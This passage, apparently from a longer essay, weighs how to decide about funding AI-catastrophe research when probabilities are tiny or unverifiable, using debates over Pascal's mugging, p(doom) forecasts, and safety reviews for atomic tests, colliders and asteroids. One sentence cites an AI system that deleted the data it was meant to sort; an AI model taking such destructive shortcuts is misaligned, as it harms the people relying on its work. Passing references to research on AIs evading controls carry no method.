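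Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. These results are good reasons to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe because it feels negligible. They are weaker reasons to distrust intuitions about a probability of one in 10<sup>100</sup>, because rounding it down to zero is a much smaller error.

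Kosonen sets out a more rigorous argument in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. Suppose people on Earth can either add one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of adding eleven. Luck determines how many happy lives are added on a distant planet that they can't affect. If the gamble on Earth would pay off, the planet gains none. Otherwise it gains between one and ten, and each number has a 9% chance overall. The table shows how many lives the two places gain in total.

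| Total lives gained | If Earth plays safe | If Earth gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling moves one percentage point of probability from the worst result to the best and changes nothing else, so it must be better overall. But it would be odd if what people on Earth should do depended on events on a planet they can't affect, so the gamble must also be better without the planet. This leads to fanaticism, because the same construction works for a one-in-a-billion chance of just over a billion lives, and for any smaller chance.

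Kosonen also shows that the two principles behind this argument contradict each other if gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes, so at least one of them needs a restriction. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* has since defended a related argument against other philosophers' objections. Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who accepts it, along with a few modest assumptions, must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite reward. That person remains vulnerable to arguments like the mugger's, including Pascal's wager on God.

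### Ignoring small probabilities

Others would ignore the mugger. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* for doing so whatever the stakes. The usual defence of maximising expected utility is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Monton replies that we only live once, so a person who keeps taking bets with tiny chances of success will probably die before winning one.

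Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that the results of countless people's decisions can average out. This is a good answer for donors who support thousands of unrelated projects, but it is less convincing for human extinction, which can happen only once and would affect everybody's average at once.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith points out that real people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision. He argues that since they may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, they must also be allowed to ignore outcomes whose probability is within a small margin of error of zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need its own margin of error, and so would the next, until people could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also wouldn't stop the mugger, because when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, Smith sets the margin below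 the probability of the least likely one. Pascal would still have to count the 1,000 quadrillion days.

A fixed threshold leads to odd choices near it. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would accept a 0.99 in a million risk of human extinction to avoid a 1.01 in a million risk of a single death. They would also have to decide what counts as one outcome, because any event is very improbable if described in enough detail, as the mathematician's working day and the daily road crossing both illustrate. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding this either brings back fanatical verdicts or gives people circular preferences.

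One could instead keep multiplying probabilities by payoffs but give the mugger's story a probability so low that no promise can outweigh it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that someone this confident would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared. If a person treated the danger from AI the same way, no incident, however alarming, could make them take it seriously.

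### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that Pascal can keep his wallet and go on maximising expected value. The mugger draws his attention to one remote possibility, that paying will bring a vast reward. Pascal overlooks others, such as a second magician who gives the same reward to anyone who refuses. He has no reason to think either possibility is more likely, so they cancel out. If anything, the mugger's request is evidence that he has no magical powers, since a being with unlimited powers would hardly need 10 livres.

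Yudkowsky had already considered this kind of reply and doubted that the possibilities would cancel exactly. With stakes of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, even the slightest imbalance would determine the choice. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, from his position, has no reason to favor either side. This seems right for magicians, since nobody has any evidence about them.

The reply is useful because it doesn't depend on how small the probability is. Hiller and Hasan would still count the slight chance that one car journey worsens climate change, because the journey is more likely to do harm than good. The same test for AI safety research is whether a project is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Research into how AI systems evade their controls probably meets this test, although the findings might also help someone build a system that evades them better. If a project were as likely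 to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, it would be worthless even with a p(doom) of 50%.

### Where the dispute begins to matter

*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025) observes that people have discussed how to respond to Pascalian wagers much more than how small a probability must be to make a wager Pascalian. Lewis suggests that a probability of one in 100 is definitely not small enough and that one in 10 billion reasonably is.

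The probability that matters to a funder is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the study would prevent it. Suppose a $10 million study has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the combined probability is about 4 in a million. If it is 0.01%, the most that LeCun's estimate allows, the combined probability is one in 10 million. It would fall to one in 10 billion only if the funder put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10 million, and this calculation doesn't show whether anyone can justify so low a figure.

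Ordinary arithmetic may rule the study out before these theories matter. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that bednets prevent a child's death for about $3,710, so $10 million would save about 2,700 children. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the study does better than bednets as long as its chance of preventing their deaths is above one in 3 million. The study easily meets that threshold on the superforecasters' figure and falls short on LeCun's, and neither result depends on these theories.

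The theories matter to funders who would accept worse odds. A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death would fund the study at odds as low as one in 8 billion. Someone who counts Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would prefer the study to bednets at odds as low as about one in 4 trillion. For both, the dispute begins somewhere below one in a million, where a funder who maximises expected value would pay for the study but one who ignores very small chances might refuse.

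## Whether unverifiable probabilities should count

Whether the $10 million study did better than bednets depended on whose estimate of the danger the funder believed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the forecasts, but they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would hurt companies that may not believe in the danger, and the government won't persuade them with a number that nobody can justify.

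### Where a number could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three things a forecaster can offer a sceptic in support of a probability: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash by using a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

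Scott Alexander worries about AI much more than they do but agrees that such comparisons settle little. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he points out that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk of roughly 0%. But he adds that about a dozen times in human evolution, a more intelligent species has arisen from an older one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk of 100%.

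Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough for a reliable estimate. Researchers have compiled a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular relationship between how many people an attack kills and how rare it is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends this trend to an attack that kills everyone and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. titotal advises against taking the result seriously, because the trend holds over three powers of ten and would have to hold for another seven. If the trend curved downwards very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

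With a good theory, forecasters can extrapolate further from their data. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computing power would match a human brain. These are much less reliable, and they don't help predict whether people would lose control of AI.

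That leaves personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of argument. The reasons participants wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone could have offered. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

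The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that forecasters can use precedents to estimate the probability of each step towards extinction, then multiply the estimates. AI already beats people in narrow fields such as chess, which is some guide to whether it will do so in general. One AI system deleted the data it was supposed to sort quickly, a precedent for AI doing something other than what people wanted. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

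These precedents are evidence, but they don't determine a number. If they leave the probability of each of the three steps somewhere between 10% and 90%, the product can range from 0.1% to 73%, so the forecasters could disagree even more than they did in the tournament. Forecasters can also easily forget that the steps affect each other. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. Still, Tokson's method shows at which step people disagree, and a researcher can start there.

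One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody deflects one, and then estimate how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may have assumed a lot of safety work or very little, so a government can't tell from that figure how much difference more work would make.

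### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A forecaster could point to a good track record instead of explaining an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record isn't enough to tell whether someone exaggerates small risks. Two forecasters, F and G, predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

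Two common scoring rules should favour F. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But F's advantage is hard to see:

1. Only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%. On all the others, G does just as well as F.
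2. On those unlikely events, F's expected advantage is around 0.01 with the logarithmic score and around 0.01<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0001, with the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage is a hundred times smaller, or around 0.0001 and 0.000001.
4. Luck matters far more. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically strays from its expected value by the square root of 0.1/N. This has to be well below F's advantage before F can reliably come out ahead.

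F and G would each have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

That is too strong, because the numbers are so large only if F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, the events they agreed on would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Serious exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gave 1% to 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none would happen, whereas if the risks really were 1%, there would be only about a one in 20 chance of that. The main obstacle is still the lack of a reference class, since nobody will ever have 300 results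 for human extinction, and a forecaster who is reliable about everyday risks may not be reliable about that one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to avoid very low numbers. Forecasters who think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, even though they think the risk could just as easily be negligible. But the average is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so reporting it isn't really an exaggeration.

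Narayanan and Kapoor's social explanations for inflated estimates are more plausible. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people use high estimates to justify limiting freedom. That makes sense when judging a restriction, but a research grant doesn't limit anyone's freedom, so someone deciding whether to fund a study should worry about errors in both directions.

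### Numbers and words

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as the result of experts turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

Molly Hickman, who was working for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that words are even vaguer than numerical probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another.

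Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given this a 1% chance and now raises the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. The pessimist had given it an 80% chance and only moves to 10.2%. The sceptic's increase is too big. Seeing something you thought was 1% likely can multiply your credence in anything else by at most 100, so the sceptic should go no higher than one in 10,000. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "I'm more worried than I was".

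Hickman also gives a real example. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised this to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article called "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecasts were clearly useful, but forecasters could learn from many past wars, and the outcome was soon known. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of that kind.

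The argument came back in autumn 2026, after Evan Hubinger's warning. Shendruk (*Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. The economist Tim Harford (*The problem with P(doom)*, 2026) quoted Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% "not unreasonable" but adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

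Harford says people often make predictions to start a conversation, get attention or build a reputation, and that even an accurate prediction may not help anybody decide what to do. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks the company should have hired a science-fiction writer. The example is a reason to study how an AI catastrophe might happen, which we can't learn from a percentage.

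Harford also describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster". AI systems in the project forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe the smaller disasters and may learn from them about the larger ones, although titotal's terrorism example shows the risk of extrapolating a trend too far. The systems estimate the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

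### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks the future of AI is unpredictable, but he took this as a reason to press on. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observed that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring, from the scientific revolution to the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He answered predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like any other future one might imagine, and wrote that "we should take the plunge".

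Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, they would have no idea what to expect, but their uncertainty would not be reassuring.

Alexander tries to find a stronger version of the argument. One version gives extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but anyone could then lower that estimate by thinking of another hundred harmless reasons for the starship's visit. Another version treats the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander recalls that doctors early in the Covid pandemic said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

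Cowen's agnosticism has a similar flaw. Each specific scenario can be unlikely even if catastrophe overall is not, since forty separate routes with a 0.25% chance each add up to 10%. Calling catastrophe "distant" is also an estimate, and someone with no idea of the odds has no basis for making one.

Alexander was less fair about why Cowen wanted to go ahead. Cowen also argued that the stability Americans are used to will end with or without AI, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that waiting might hand the lead to China. Someone could accept all this and still think the danger is considerable. Cowen supported work on alignment and had funded some of it. According to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen complained that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom. So Cowen's essay is a poor source for anyone who wants to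 argue against studying the risk.

Uncertainty doesn't justify alarm either. Alexander says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but the probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a half if the options are "extinction or no extinction", and a third if they are "extinction, disempowerment or neither". titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The man thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. This is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Alexander, who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, accepts that a figure like this needs specific arguments behind it.

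Some readers accused Narayanan and Kapoor of claiming to know too much themselves. After arguing that nobody can estimate the risk, they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase it, and Hickman asked by how much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they explain that if only a few companies have powerful AI, many products will share the same flaws and few researchers will have the access they need for safety work. It takes less evidence to show that a policy would raise a risk than to show that the risk is 3%. But these reasons are also judgements about a situation that has never arisen, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss other people's judgements on that ground alone.

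### How forecasters have done on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, are useful, because people can check them within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions from its 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group gave to AI doing as well as it did.

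| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably make all four mistakes, so they aren't independent. The forecasters expected too much progress in green technology, so they weren't simply slow to believe in change. Across the 38 questions, experts in the relevant field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because trained forecasters tend to do better than experts, but these results don't support that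 for AI.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so Shendruk is wrong to think combining them is useless in general. But it doesn't remove an error that most forecasters share, and an earlier experiment suggests this kind of error is hard to correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, reports that Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

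*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent scoring of forecasts and covers 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one, which AI had found and a computer had checked. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The researchers in that survey estimated the risk of extinction while expecting much slower progress than occurred.

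Forecasters did better on some shorter-range questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The one clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than the median forecast.

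We can't tell from this record whose estimate of extinction to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, people who had been more accurate on short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. But the record can change how fast we expect AI to progress. The expert panel of 2026 put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and thought rapid progress was 30% likely would put the risk at 4.4%. If the recent results raised that 30% to 60%, their estimate would rise to 6.8%. Such updates call for caution, because AI's abilities can arrive early even if its effects on the world do not. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

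### Two owners with the same credence

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask for the evidence behind a forecast. When that evidence doesn't exist yet, a call for study is a request to look for it. Rejecting the forecast is therefore a poor reason to reject the study, unless the forecast was the only reason to think there was anything to find.

A shaky estimate can even make a study more valuable. Suppose two owners of cracked houses both put the chance of collapse at 1%. As before, a collapse would cost 1,000 and new foundations 20, so neither should pay for foundations yet. One owner's figure comes from records of thousands of identical houses, 1% of which fell down for reasons that no surveyor can detect. The other sees a 90% chance that the house stands on solid rock, where the chance of collapse is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it stands over an old mine, where the chance of collapse is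 9.1%. The average is 1%.

The owner who is worried about a mine can drill a hole to check. If there is a mine, the owner pays 20 for foundations instead of an expected loss of 91, which saves 71. This happens one time in ten, so drilling is worth 7.1. Drilling is worth nothing to the owner with the excellent records, because no result would change what they do.

AI is more like the house that might stand over a mine, since people disagree about whether superintelligence is near and whether anyone could control it. But research on AI risk, like drilling under the house, only helps if it can settle the question. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements in the tournament to broader differences in worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted in 2024 that much evidence could change people's minds either way. If no possible research could do so, the uncertainty would give nobody a reason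 to fund it.

Yet *AI as Normal Technology* makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal and calls for more funding for research on AI's risks, though with different priorities from most people who call for study. It says that current safety research concentrates too heavily on what AI systems can do, and that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. It also suggests joint projects between researchers with opposing worldviews, and rules requiring companies to report when their systems cause harm. All of this could produce evidence that either side would have to take seriously.

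Unreliable estimates make it harder to decide how much to spend. Even the middle half of the experts' estimates in the tournament spanned a factor of 48, so a study that removes a fixed share of the risk would be worth 48 times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom. A government can fund a few cheap projects without knowing where in that range the true risk lies, but it can't use the median to justify a large budget, let alone a halt to AI development.

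Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose the more drastic options. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces their May 2026 essay on the downsides of such intervention. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its argument that these interventions restrict activity "based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". A licensing scheme or a ban would restrict activity in this way, but a grant to study how AI agents escape their controls would not.

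## What it takes to rule a catastrophe out

One of Bengio's reasons for studying AI risk is to make sure that the probability of extinction is infinitesimal. Physicists have tried to give similar assurance about nuclear explosions and particle colliders, and astronomers have partly managed it for asteroids. Their experience helps show how much a study can rule out and who has to conduct it for others to believe the results.

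### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists designing the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction could spread until the whole atmosphere burned. Because the project was secret, the people who raised the question also answered it. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory.

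Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the analysis in report LA-602 in August 1946. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so to exaggerate the danger, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they collided. The losses were still greater at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably thin only at temperatures that would require far larger bombs than anyone was planning, and they found a further effect that would stop the reaction even at those temperatures.

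They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". The first bomb test had taken place more than a year earlier. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that physicists knew before the test that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. But Teller wrote in October 1945 that the test had carried more risk than later bombs would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

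The best-known figure from this episode has no calculation behind it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that it had turned out to be slightly less. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) points out that no such probability can be derived from LA-602. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

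Physicists later ruled out the danger more convincingly by asking what it would take to cause it. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a 20-million-megaton bomb could ignite the oceans if they held twenty times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 the press asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, could destroy the Earth when it started smashing gold nuclei together. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered a black hole, a change in the vacuum that would spread through the universe at the speed of light, and strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of an unusual form of matter. A dangerous strangelet would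 absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet into the same matter.

This could happen only if strange matter was stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, the lumps had a negative charge, and RHIC could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. They also used the cosmic-ray argument, which is that fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times, mostly at lower energies than RHIC's, without destroying the Moon. RHIC was expected to produce only about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions.

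Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the argument. If strangelets form only when nuclei as heavy as gold collide at RHIC's energies, and only at rest relative to the collision, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit on the risk. A separate group led by Alvaro de Rújula at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, instead used the rate at which stars explode. The group put the risk at less than 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years and described this as safe.

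Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. He argued that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone was not enough to justify running one. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Kent also compared the limit with British rules on nuclear waste, which require any risk of killing about five people to be below one in a million per year. Applied to everyone on Earth, the same standard would require a risk below about 10<sup>-15</sup> per year, two million times lower than de Rújula's limit.

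The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not an estimate of what RHIC would do. Someone who has driven a new route 1,000 times without an accident can be fairly confident that the risk per trip is below one in 300, but it could be far lower. Kent makes this distinction and accepts that the true risk from RHIC may be zero. His criticism is still fair, because the physicists had presented their limits as sufficient reassurance. The Brookhaven reviewers' first draft said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, and relied instead on the physics that made strangelets implausible. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven didn't seek approval again based on the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

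CERN's managers commissioned their own reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), one in 2003 and another just before it opened in 2008. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the planet, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. The team therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Because these stars have survived so long, the team concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

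The law professor Eric Johnson was less impressed. His *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the reasons for confidence kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 review concluded that any black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN then commissioned the work on dense stars.

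Johnson also objects that CERN was judging its own machine. He writes that all five reviewers in 2008 came from its theory division, although the review lists one of them at a Russian institute. John Ellis, a member of the team, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always answered the latest worry. Ellis may have been right about the physics, but people who doubt a laboratory won't be reassured by a review whose outcome the reviewers considered certain. Both colliders went on to run for years without a catastrophe, as the physicists predicted, but that record is too short to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from a risk of one in a million.

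### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a problem with any very low estimate. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance if the expert's argument is sound. The argument could rest on a false theory, a model that leaves something out, or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

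P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the risk is one in a billion if the expert's argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is flawed, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

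A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. De Rújula's group needed about 30 steps to reach its limit for RHIC, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. Physicists at Los Alamos were right about the atmosphere, but a bomb they tested in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

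The cosmic-ray argument also had a flaw that its authors missed. When RHIC had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They calculated a new limit based on how late the Earth formed, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this correction contains a "fundamental error", because it works only if catastrophes are as effective at preventing planets from forming as at destroying them afterwards.

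The hardest number to estimate is the risk of catastrophe if the argument against it is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this number is for the LHC, and the overall risk estimate depends heavily on it.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
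| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A collider can still be safe if the argument for its safety is mistaken. We then fall back on the probability of catastrophe we had reason to assign without the argument. For dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world, that probability is practically zero. Physicists who think strangelets are almost as implausible can therefore accept the formula and still reject the one-in-a-million figure, but they need a reason for their confidence that doesn't depend on the argument in question.

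If two arguments that a catastrophe won't happen each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, the overall risk falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC safety work for combining arguments like this. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should carry an electric charge, and the Earth has survived even though it would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays. If they neither evaporate nor carry a charge, the survival of dense stars limits how dangerous they can be. Kent cautions that theoretical and astronomical arguments of this kind aren't fully independent, because both use some of the same physics.

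Even so, Ord and colleagues wanted people from outside physics to help estimate the chance of a flaw in CERN's report and decide how much risk was acceptable.

### Finding the asteroids

Astronomers have reduced the estimated risk from asteroids mainly by looking for them. NASA set out to find 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids more than a kilometre across, any of which could cause a global catastrophe. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (2015) reports that about 1,000 objects of this size were thought to account for 90% of the danger, and that surveys have "mostly retired" the risk that one will hit Earth unexpectedly.

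Suppose there are 1,000 such asteroids, each equally likely to hit the Earth this century. If astronomers find 900 and calculate that all of them will miss, the estimated risk falls by 90%. The estimate falls because we know more about the orbits, which haven't changed. A search like this is reassuring only because it could also have found an asteroid on course to hit us, which would have raised the estimate.

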